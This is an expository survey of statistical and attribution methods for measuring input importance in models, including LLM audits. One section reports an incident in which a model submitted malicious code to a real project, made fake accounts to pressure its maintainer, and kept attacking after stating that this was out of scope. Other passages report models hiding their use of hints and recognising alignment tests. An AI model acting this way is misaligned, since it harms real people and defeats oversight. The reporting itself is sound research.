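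Researchers in language processing have long trained models on part of the input to check their datasets. In *natural language inference*, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) reports that a simple classifier trained on the hypothesis alone was right about 67% of the time on a standard dataset, compared with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the hypotheses left clues, such as using "not" more often in contradictions.

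This result gives an upper bound on the premise's intrinsic importance, measured by accuracy. As with squared error, the bound is the reduced model's error, about 0.33 here, plus a small margin for sampling error.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) warned against the reverse inference in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. If a hypothesis-only model does badly, either the model is poor or the premise is useful, but the premise may be useful only because of a trivial pattern that spans both sentences. They built artificial datasets with such patterns, which no model given only one of the sentences could detect. In the real dataset, a hypothesis-only model supplemented with simple patterns from the premise solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had classed as hard. So a high importance for the premise doesn't show that solving the task requires understanding the premise.

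Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that takes the limits of a model into account in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a model that can't decrypt it can't use that information. *V-information* therefore replaces the oracle with the best predictor in a chosen family, such as all linear models. (This V is the family and not the predictiveness score.) Hewitt and colleagues (2021) extended it to information beyond a baseline in *Conditional probing*:

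I(X → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, X)

Here H is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any member of the family achieves with the given inputs. If the family contains every predictor, the measure equals the deviance version of ψ before scaling. With a smaller family, an analyst only has to find the best member of that family, which is easy for linear models. In that case the result measures how much a linear model could gain from the input, and a large network might gain more or less.

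### Which texts, and has the model seen them?

People use the same language model for letters, exams and computer programs, so there is no single population of prompts. An analyst has to choose a population and an outcome. A result about conversations on a public website doesn't carry over to loan applications.

The held-out records also have to be new to the model. Cross-fitting ensures this for a model trained from scratch, but not for a language model pretrained on much of the web, which may include the held-out records and their correct answers. Every fold's model starts from the same pretrained weights, so moving records between folds doesn't help.

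Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the 10,000 questions in a benchmark and gets 70% of the others right. An analyst removes an introductory sentence that is useless for answering the questions. Without it, the model no longer recalls the memorised answers, and its accuracy falls from 73% to 70%. If its other answers stay the same, the standard error is about 0.0017, so the useless sentence appears to have an importance of 0.03, more than 17 standard errors above zero. Memorisation can also hide an important input if the remaining words are enough to trigger recall.

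The safest way to avoid memorised answers is to use records created after the developers trained the model. Private records can also work if the developers never had access to them. Memorisation matters less in an audit of what a frozen model relies on, because memorised answers are part of the model's behaviour. The auditor still needs a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use, and an old benchmark probably contains too many memorised prompts.

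### Testing whether the content of a response matters

Before applying a statistical method to a text, analysts usually convert it to an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to test whether the content of a language model's response helps predict its rating once its length and other recorded characteristics are known. Length matters because automated judges tend to prefer longer responses, and models trained on such ratings can score higher by being wordy.

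Liu and colleagues first checked how often existing tests give false positives on such data. They kept the real embeddings and recorded characteristics from two datasets but simulated the ratings from the characteristics alone, so the true importance of the embeddings was zero. Five tests, the intrinsic-importance test of Williamson and colleagues and four versions of a test called pMIT, rejected zero importance in up to 81% of runs at the 5% level. Liu and colleagues' own test, CLEAR, rejected it in 4.8% to 6.0% of runs.

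The 81% is the highest rate among the five tests and may not belong to the intrinsic-importance test. Liu and colleagues' other simulations suggest how much the tests can differ. The table shows false alarm rates with 500 records, 20 recorded characteristics and 30 useless inputs. PCM stands for projected covariance measure, and the columns give the shape of the relationship between the characteristics and the outcome. In the last column, the useless inputs also depend nonlinearly on the characteristics.

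| Test | Linear | Radial | Exponential | Nonlinear throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, cross-fitted | 6.2% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Intrinsic importance | 2.8% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| PCM | 7.8% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| pMIT, basic version | 6.4% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| pMIT, enhanced, many splits | 10.8% | 8.6% | 95.6% | 8.0% |

The intrinsic-importance test was too cautious in three populations and produced false alarms at three times the intended rate in the fourth. In that fourth population, the false-alarm rate was still 12.2% with 1,000 records.

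Errors in the fitted models are the likely cause. The full model had to learn from 50 inputs and the reduced one from only 20. A badly fitted full model makes inputs look less important, which would explain the low rates. False alarms require the reduced model to be the worse one, which can happen if the extra inputs are related to the recorded characteristics. For example, an embedding partly encodes a text's length, so a full model can use it to correct a mistake that the reduced model makes about length. The exponential population also produces a few very large outcomes, which could make the normal approximation poor.

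pMIT is more directly exposed to such mistakes. It fits a baseline model to the recorded characteristics, and then trains a second model to predict the baseline's errors from all the inputs. If the baseline has missed part of the effect of length, the second model can find it, and the test then attributes it to the content.

CLEAR avoids fitting any model to the embeddings. Its simpler version has four steps.

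1. Divide the records into two halves. On one half, fit a baseline model that predicts the rating from the recorded characteristics.
2. On the other half, subtract the baseline's prediction from each rating to get a residual.
3. Link each response to the few responses whose embeddings are most similar to its own. With 1,700 responses, the default is seven.
4. For each link, multiply the two residuals. Add up the products and divide by the square root of the sum of their squares.

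If content adds nothing, the products average zero and the result follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. If similar responses tend to get similar ratings for reasons the baseline doesn't capture, the products tend to be positive. The products vary even when the importance is zero, so the test still works there, unlike the ordinary interval for ψ. The cross-fitted version swaps the two halves and combines the results.

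CLEAR still needs an accurate baseline. Responses with similar embeddings often have similar lengths, so if the baseline models length incorrectly, linked responses will have similar errors. With 10,000 links, residual noise of variance 1 and a shared error of typical size 0.1, the test statistic shifts by about one standard deviation, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 17%. In the exponential simulation, the outcome was the sum of five curves, one per characteristic, plus noise. CLEAR's baseline was a generalised additive model, which assumes that form, so the comparison favoured CLEAR.

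CLEAR also detected real effects well. When the extra inputs had a quadratic effect in the radial population, it found the effect in 96.4% of runs with 1,000 records, compared with 32.2% for the best competitor. It can miss an effect that changes direction with the recorded characteristics, such as a style that raises the ratings of short responses and lowers those of long ones, because positive and negative products then cancel. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and uses neural networks to estimate the quantities it needs. Its test is designed to stay accurate even when the errors in those estimates shrink slowly. Liu and colleagues compared this test with CLEAR in only a few settings because it takes so much computation.

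### What the ratings responded to

Liu and colleagues then applied CLEAR to three sets of real ratings. In OpenAssistant, volunteers scored the quality of replies written by people. In PRM800K, annotators checked a model's mathematical solutions for errors. In the third set, a small language model, Mistral-7B, judged pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same prompt.

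Each test's result depends on how the records happen to be split, so Liu and colleagues ran each test 200 times on each dataset and reported twice the median p-value.

| Ratings | Records | CLEAR, cross-fitted | CLEAR runs with p below 0.05 | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human quality scores | 3,400 | 0.0020 | 196 of 200 | 0.0771 |
| Human error labels | 1,000 | 0.0681 | 117 of 200 | 0.2911 |
| Mistral's preferences | 3,000 | 0.0008 | 200 of 200 | 0.2093 |

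The repeated runs matter because an analyst who ran CLEAR only once on the error labels (second row) would have had a more than 50% chance of reporting a significant result.

For the human scores, CLEAR certifies that replies with different embeddings get different average scores even when their lengths and numbers of annotations are the same. This doesn't show that better content gets higher scores. The only recorded characteristic of the prompt was its length, so the difference may arise because replies about some topics received lower scores.

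The Mistral result is less open to this objection, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the analysis adjusted for which models wrote them. The outcome is a frozen model's output, so the result describes the judge itself on real pairs. It shows that length and the identity of the models don't fully account for Mistral's preferences. CLEAR doesn't measure how much of those preferences they leave unexplained, or identify which features of the responses Mistral preferred.

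The encoder that produced the embeddings was released in 2021, before volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant replies, so it can't have trained on them.

### When the rest of the text is also an embedding

The characteristics that Liu and colleagues held fixed were plain numbers. An analyst who removes part of a text usually has to hold the rest fixed, which is much harder.

Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, distinguish between embedding the text being tested and embedding the text held fixed. If analysts embed only the tested text, they may lose information and miss a real effect, but they don't create false alarms. If they embed the text held fixed, they can find an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose they test whether polite replies to online posts get more votes, given the post. The embedding may capture a post's topic but not its opinion, and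 unpopular opinions may draw replies that are ruder and get fewer votes. Among posts with the same embedding, polite replies would then get more votes even if politeness had no effect.

They give an exact formula for the false correlation. Let X be the politeness of the reply and Y its votes, and suppose that the two are independent once the full post is known. Adjusting for the embedding instead of the post leaves a correlation of size

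|λ| √(R²X R²Y)

R²X is the share of the remaining variance in politeness that the full post would explain but the embedding doesn't, and R²Y is the same share for votes. λ is the correlation between the two missing parts. The bias disappears if the embedding captures everything relevant to either politeness or votes, or if what it misses about one is unrelated to what it misses about the other. A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias and only makes the test more certain to reject.

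Thams and Lundborg measured the size of the bias in practice by having a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, write a comment on each of 3,000 posts and, separately, a summary of the same post. The only link between the comment and the summary was the post, so their true correlation given the post was zero. The sentiment scores of the two texts had a correlation of 0.516 before adjustment. Adjusting for the post's embedding lowered this only to 0.215 with one encoder and 0.232 with another. Adjusting for Qwen3's own internal states, averaged over the post, did no better. Because the comments and summaries were new, pretraining overlap can't explain the result.

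The proposed remedy is to declare in advance how much information the embedding might miss. If an analyst assumes that using the embedding instead of the full post makes the best predictions of X and Y at most 10% worse in mean squared error, the false correlation is at most 0.091. An observed correlation of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02 is overwhelming evidence in the ordinary test, but its p-value is about 0.07 after allowing for this bias. But nothing in the data confirms the 10% figure. In the experiment with generated text, a tolerance equal to half the true loss of information gave almost as many false alarms as the ordinary test. With a tolerance equal to the full loss, the test detected only the strongest effects.

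*Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) separates this problem from ordinary fitting errors. In some of its simulations, the embedding held fixed contained everything needed, and tests based on PCM raised too many false alarms with 1,000 records but not with 10,000. When the analysis left out the relevant embedding, the excess remained at 10,000 records. The false alarms in Liu and colleagues' simulations must come from fitting errors or a poor normal approximation, because the simulated ratings depended only on numbers available to every test.

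Sometimes an analyst can avoid embedding the fixed text by comparing cases that share it. Thams and Lundborg did this with 49,050 replies to 18,743 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When they compared replies to the same comment, that comment couldn't explain why polite replies got more votes. This comparison gave a valid benchmark, whereas adjusting for an embedding left correlations close to those with no adjustment. A lender can't do the same with loan letters, because no two applicants write letters that differ only in the occupation.

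### Changing a prompt and comparing the answers

With a frozen language model, the analyst can create the missing comparison by editing the prompt. But the model often samples each token at random, so an answer that changes after an edit might also have changed without it.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) deal with this by comparing many answers. Their method is called distribution-based perturbation analysis.

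1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the edited one.
2. Convert the answers to embeddings. Calculate how similar the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers after the edit.
3. Measure the distance between these two sets of similarities.
4. Shuffle the labels "original" and "edited" among all 2k answers many times, and recalculate the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one, counting the real one as one of the shuffles.

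If the edit has no effect, all 2k answers come from the same distribution and the labels are arbitrary, so the false alarm rate is correct at any sample size and with any embedding. A poor embedding only makes real changes harder to detect. For example, it may give "approve" and "do not approve" nearly the same vector.

Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and roles such as comedian or child to change them. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but two of the four other roles did. For GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, but three of the others did. They report no such pattern for smaller models, although their results for Llama-3.1-8B show the same counts as for GPT-3.5.

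A significant result certifies that one edit to one prompt changed the distribution of one model's answers. A nonsignificant result doesn't certify that the answers are stable, since it can also come from having too few samples. The size of the distance doesn't help much, because it is well above zero even when nothing has changed. In this experiment, distances as high as 0.28 were not significant, while one of 0.24 was. The analysis also ran 72 tests, which would produce about four false positives if no role had any effect.

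To draw conclusions about a population of prompts, an auditor has to sample prompts too. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues generated patient records and asked models for advice on heart disease. Under the British guidelines, some edits to a record, such as a new name, should not change the advice, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should. They compared how often each model's answers changed after each kind of edit. The best model depended on what rate of unwanted changes the user would tolerate, with Phi-3 best at 1% and Mistral-7B best at 5%.

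Random outputs also seem to rule out a tight upper bound on reliance, because the bound for a frozen credit model depended on its score having no noise. But an auditor can run a language model twice on the same prompt, whereas a lender can't observe the same loan twice. For a numerical output such as a rating, let Y and Y′ be two outputs for the same prompt, and Ỹ the output after redrawing the input. Then

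½ E[(Y − Ỹ)²] − ½ E[(Y − Y′)²]

removes the noise and leaves the total effect of the input on the model's average output. The auditor can put an ordinary confidence interval around it, as long as each prompt is an independent draw.

### Inserting a hint

Hint experiments apply the same idea to multiple-choice questions. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. Models then chose A more often on new questions but almost never gave the pattern as their reason. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave newer models hints, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option, and selected the questions where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1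 in 39%.

Some switches happen by chance, and we can estimate roughly how many by counting switches to options the hint didn't point to. Suppose that, in 1,000 four-option questions, the hint always points to an option that the model didn't choose at first. After the hint, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and a total of 60 switch to the two remaining options. If random switches are equally likely to land on any option, about 30 of the 200 are random and the hint caused about 170.

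Such an experiment has a great statistical advantage over an audit of postcodes, because the analyst decides which questions get a hint and which option it favours, and so knows the exact distribution of the hint given the question. Floodgate and the redrawing methods require this kind of knowledge, which a lender rarely has about postcodes. The experiment can therefore certify how often a hint changes the answer, but only for a population of questions with inserted hints, which may be unlike anything that users write.

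It certifies much less about the model's reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR followed up with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it to use it, the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it. The rates for simple hints therefore don't apply to complicated ones.

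### An edit that changed the answers but not the actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used edited prompts in 2026 to investigate an incident in its own tests. During a cybersecurity exercise in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated, which raised the question of whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

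Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 randomly chosen statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

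After about four edits, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model can't have ignored the summary, because the edits changed its answers and the instruction stopped most of the attacks. So how much a model relies on an input depends on which output the auditor measures. An auditor who only asked questions would have concluded that the model took the maintainer's status into account.

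For the instruction, 3 attacks in 25 runs give a 95% confidence interval for the attack rate of about 3% to 31%. Even 25 attacks in 25 runs would be compatible at the 95% level with a true rate of 89%. These figures cover repeated continuations of one transcript about one maintainer, so they don't measure how often the model would attack in other exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models on them. They found that other models made the same kind of attack.

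Six of the seven models in the replay, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their behavior was clear for just three models, all from Anthropic.

The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which produced no attacks to analyse. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that it might be taking an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often. A confidence interval describes only how a model behaves in the replay, and a model that can recognise a replay may behave differently in real use.

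## Comparison with attribution methods

A refused applicant wants to know what counted in their own case, which an average over many applicants doesn't show. Attribution methods score each input for its part in a single output of a frozen model. The best known include SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME.

### Three ways to score one output

SHAP divides up the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. Like the Shapley importance described earlier, it adds the inputs in random order, but an input's score is the average change in the expected output for this applicant, not in predictiveness. This requires an expected output v(S) when only the inputs in S are known, and there are two common ways to fill in the others:

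marginal: v(S) = E[f(xS, X-S)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]

The marginal version draws the missing inputs from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them from people who share the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two generally agree only when the inputs are independent.

In the earlier example, the inputs X1 and X2 are always equal, Model A outputs X1, and Model B outputs X2. For a person whose inputs are both 1, in a population where they average 0, marginal SHAP gives X1 and X2 scores of 1 and 0 for Model A, and 0 and 1 for Model B. Conditional SHAP gives each input one half for both models. Marginal SHAP therefore identifies the input that each model uses, but only by running the models on combinations of inputs that no applicant has.

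Integrated gradients compares the applicant x with a chosen baseline x′, such as all zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

φj = (xj − x′j) ∫₀¹ ∂jf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

LIME draws random points near the applicant, runs the model on them, fits a linear regression to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

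SHAP and integrated gradients give scores that add up to the model's output for the applicant minus the average or baseline output, a property called *completeness* that LIME's coefficients lack.

### One function, several answers

Suppose a model computes f = X1²X2 from independent standard normal inputs, and the applicant has X1 = 1 and X2 = 2. The output for the applicant is 2, and the average output is 0.

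For SHAP, the expected output stays at 0 when only X1 is known, because X2 averages zero. It rises to 2 when only X2 is known, because X1² averages 1. It is also 2 when both are known, so X1 adds nothing in either order and SHAP gives X2 all the credit. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives X1 the integral of 4α², or 4/3, and X2 the integral of 2α², or 2/3.

| Measure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
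| SHAP | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| LIME, least squares on normal draws with variance 0.1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Unscaled intrinsic importance, if Y = f + noise | 2 | 3 |

LIME's scores are close to the slopes at this point, 4 for X1 and 1 for X2. SHAP gives X1 a score of zero because this applicant's X1² equals the average, even though raising X1 from 1 to 1.1 would raise the output from 2 to 2.42. For another applicant, with X1 = 2 and X2 = 0, SHAP and integrated gradients score both inputs zero, although raising X2 by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.4.

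Analysts often rank inputs by averaging their absolute SHAP values over many people. Here the averages are 0.39 for X1 and 0.80 for X2, so X2 looks about twice as important as X1, but its intrinsic importance is only 1.5 times as large.

SHAP scores also depend on the comparison group. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model X1 − X2² and a person with X2 = 4. If X2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its SHAP value is −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the value is +12. The slope at X2 = 4 is −8 for both populations, so this person should lower X2 to get a higher score. In practice the comparison group is a background dataset that the analyst picks, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a different dataset changes the quantity being approximated.

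### The impossibility result

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone who has only the attributions can tell how the model responds to a change in one input. They treat this as a test between two possible behaviours, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls with it. The test has to work for every model in the class being considered. Someone who guesses without looking at the model can detect 50% of falling models with a 50% false alarm rate, or 90% with a 90% false alarm rate. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based on a complete and linear attribution does better.

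*Linear* here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes the user asks about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

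The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant. If a model uses only income, then by completeness income's score is the applicant's output minus the average output. Changing the outputs for people with very different incomes can move that average, and therefore the score, to any value without changing the outputs for anyone near the applicant. In a simple case, income x is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1 and the applicant is at 0. Income then scores zero in the models x, −x and 0, although the output rises with income in the first, falls in the second and stays constant in the third.

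Bilodeau and colleagues worry about cases like a study of cancer trials, where researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or not, and the proof needs an input that can take more than a few values. But a near-zero score is still weak evidence of no effect, since a criterion's positive and negative effects in different combinations with other criteria can cancel.

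A worst-case theorem may say little about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign from the slope about 30% of the time if the baseline averages zero and its mean square is between one half and one. (The preprint leaves out the condition that the baseline averages zero, but the result needs it.)

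They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each network they took 20 test cases, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the output. They checked whether the attributions could predict which way to move the input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images, where each pixel counted as an input.

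Gradients and LIME aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but how small depends on the model. The preprint's claim that one size works for a whole class of models is false if the class includes functions that are flat at the applicant's value and rise steeply right beside it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use this kind of freedom to reach a more general result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, meaning roughly the set's ability to fit random noise. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. Gradients become informative if the function's slope and curvature are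 known to be small, and SHAP does if the tree is known to be shallow. A developer could also make an explanation informative by vouching that it holds throughout a region around the applicant. Without such additions, they find it hard to imagine these methods satisfying the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task and then run the model on the changes they care about. Suppose an input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the lender knows that the output never changes faster than the input. The lender wants to detect whether the output changes by 0.01 or more when the input rises by up to 0.05. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is a fifth of the 0.05 range. Eleven random queries within that range would detect the change more than 90% of the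 time, with no false alarms if the output never changes.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000. The guarantee also depends on knowing how fast the output can change, which is difficult to establish for a large network. An auditor who redraws postcodes for a random sample of applicants also queries the model directly, but doesn't need this assumption because the test only supports a claim about the average.

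### The case for using attributions anyway

I have found no formal rebuttal of the theorem, but practitioners defend the methods. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that a scenario in which a method misleads is no reason to stop using it, and adds that, in its author's experience, different methods have usually given a coherent picture. It also shows that SHAP behaves well on simple models. In an additive model, plotting an input's SHAP values for many people reproduces the curve the model applies to that input.

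This defence has some force because the theorem concerns the scores for a single case. The models x, −x and 0 have the same score at 0, but plotting their scores over many incomes would show a rising line, a falling line and a flat one. However, the models in the post are easy cases because they are additive. When inputs interact, an input's SHAP value also depends on the other inputs, so the plot no longer shows one clear curve.

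Another defence of Shapley values is that they are meant to divide credit among inputs. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) distinguishes this from measuring what a part of a prompt contributes when the rest is intact. Alongside each part's Shapley value, it reports the part's effect alone and its effect when left out. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that SHAP is the only explanation with three properties, one of which is that the scores add up to the output. That is a good reason to use SHAP for dividing credit, but it doesn't mean the shares predict what happens when an input changes.

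In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function on a ring of data points for which marginal SHAP gives one input a value of zero at every point, even though the function depends on that input. This is possible because marginal SHAP also evaluates the function at points off the ring, where the function's values can be set to cancel the input's effect. The paper also offers a repair for this problem, with a guarantee.

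Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data separately before calculating SHAP values. They prove that if an input's average absolute SHAP value is then small, removing that input has little effect on the function. The result holds even for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, however poorly it approximates the exact values. But a large average does not prove that removing the input would have a large effect. The earlier model X1 − X2 outputs zero for every real case, yet both inputs get large scores after shuffling.

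Correlated inputs also make rankings unreliable. In simulations in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), SHAP ranked two correlated inputs with equal effects on the outcome in nearly random order. Switching to another version of SHAP didn't help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for simple functions with one correlated group, while scores for whole groups can succeed. Grouping helps intrinsic importance for the same reason.

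Some developers of these methods are careful about what they claim. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) introduces a relative of integrated gradients and presents it as an analysis tool, not as a certification that a model is reliable.

### Attributing an answer to its context

A language model often answers from documents in its prompt. *Context attribution* scores each passage by its contribution to the answer, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) suggests treating the high-scoring passages as citations. The paper applies the same idea to the reasoning a model writes before answering.

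Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four attribution methods in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. ContextCite, which resembles LIME, removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities of the original answer. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each passage in turn, and TracLLM adds a search that makes this practical for long contexts. TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar internal states of the model.

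Trinh and colleagues investigate a problem that arises when a passage contains information the model already learned in training. For example, if the model has learned that a command works in an old version of a programming library, removing the manual that documents this doesn't change the answer. The manual therefore gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared attribution scores before and after. Each question came with three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. Scores from the three methods based on the answer's probability shifted downwards after fine-tuning. The rankings also changed, with an average agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

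Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful, but whether they are depends on what the scores are meant to measure. On other datasets, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of removing passages well. When the model already has correct knowledge of what a passage says, a low score indicates that the model would still give the same answer without it. This is the problem of duplicate inputs again, with one copy of the information in the prompt and the other in the model's weights. Someone who deletes every low-scoring passage may therefore lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

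Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%. The test was very hard because they kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so removing either kind of passage may have made little difference.

### What each measure implies about the outcome

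SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME don't use the true outcome, so they can't show whether an input is related to it. A model that assigned risks to postcodes at random would still have SHAP values for postcode. Loss-based measures can show whether such a relationship exists, and Ewald and colleagues work out what each one implies. The table gives their results for population values.

| Measure that is not zero | What follows | Conditions |
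|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss after shuffling the input | Input and outcome are related | Among cases with the same outcome, the input is independent of the other inputs |
| Rise in loss after redrawing the input given the others | They are related even when the other inputs are known | None |
| Rise in loss after refitting without the input | They are related even when the other inputs are known | Both models are the best possible for squared error or log loss |
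| Fall in loss when the input is added to a constant prediction | Input and outcome are related | Both models are the best possible for squared error or log loss |

Redrawing an input places no conditions on the model, but the new values must come from the right distribution. An importance of zero is harder to interpret because it implies the corresponding independence only under log loss with the best possible models. For shuffling, the input must also be independent of the other inputs, both overall and among cases with the same outcome.

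Ewald and colleagues show how shuffling can mislead, using 10,000 simulated records with five inputs. X1 and X2 are nearly identical and unrelated to the outcome. X4 is a noisy copy of X3, and the outcome is X4 + X5 + X4X5 plus noise. Their linear model with interactions had an R-squared above 0.99, but it contained the term 0.36X1 − 0.36X2, which nearly cancels on unshuffled records. Shuffling broke the cancellation and made both X1 and X2 look important. Refitting and redrawing did not have this problem.

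They report that only X5 is related to the outcome once the other inputs are known, but X4 is too, because X3 doesn't determine it exactly. X4's unscaled intrinsic importance is about 0.02, compared with 2.01 for X5, so it looks like zero on a chart without confidence intervals.

### The four measures side by side

| | What it measures | Are the weights fixed? | Does it need outcome labels? | What error guarantee exists? |
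|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic importance | Predictiveness that the best possible predictor loses without the input | No, it refers to no trained model, and the standard estimate trains new ones | Yes | Large-sample intervals and tests, if the trained models approach their oracles fast enough. Near zero, the analyst must split the sample or widen the interval |
| Refit importance | Change in loss when the training procedure runs again without the input | No | Yes | Intervals for one pair of trained models from held-out records. Statements about the procedure need much more data or further assumptions |
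| Reliance | Change in a frozen model's output or loss when the input changes | Yes | Only for changes in loss | Intervals, or exact bounds on how often decisions change, for a chosen population and way of changing the input |
| Attribution | Each input's score for one output, usually relative to a baseline | Yes | No | SHAP and integrated gradients add up to a known total. Without limits on the model's complexity, the scores for one case guarantee nothing about how the output responds to a change |

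## Comparison with mechanistic interpretability

The measures in the last table all compare outputs or losses. They can show how much a credit model relies on postcode, but not whether the model uses it to look up bad neighbourhoods or to estimate local house prices. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the computation itself by finding which internal components carry an input's information and how they turn it into the output.

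Most of this work concerns transformers, the neural networks used in current language models. A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and usually a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. A component's *activations* are the numbers it produces. A *circuit* is a small part of the network that researchers believe performs a particular task.

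### Activation patching

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". To find the components responsible, researchers replace some of the model's activations with activations from another prompt. This method is called *activation patching*, and a common version has four steps.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations. Record a score g, such as how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John".
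2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". Record g again.
3. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but give the chosen heads their saved activations from the original prompt.
4. Calculate how much of the original behaviour returns:

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_original − g_corrupted)

If g is 3 on the original prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after patching, the recovery is 0.75. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), restoring just three heads of GPT-2 gave an average recovery of 0.96.

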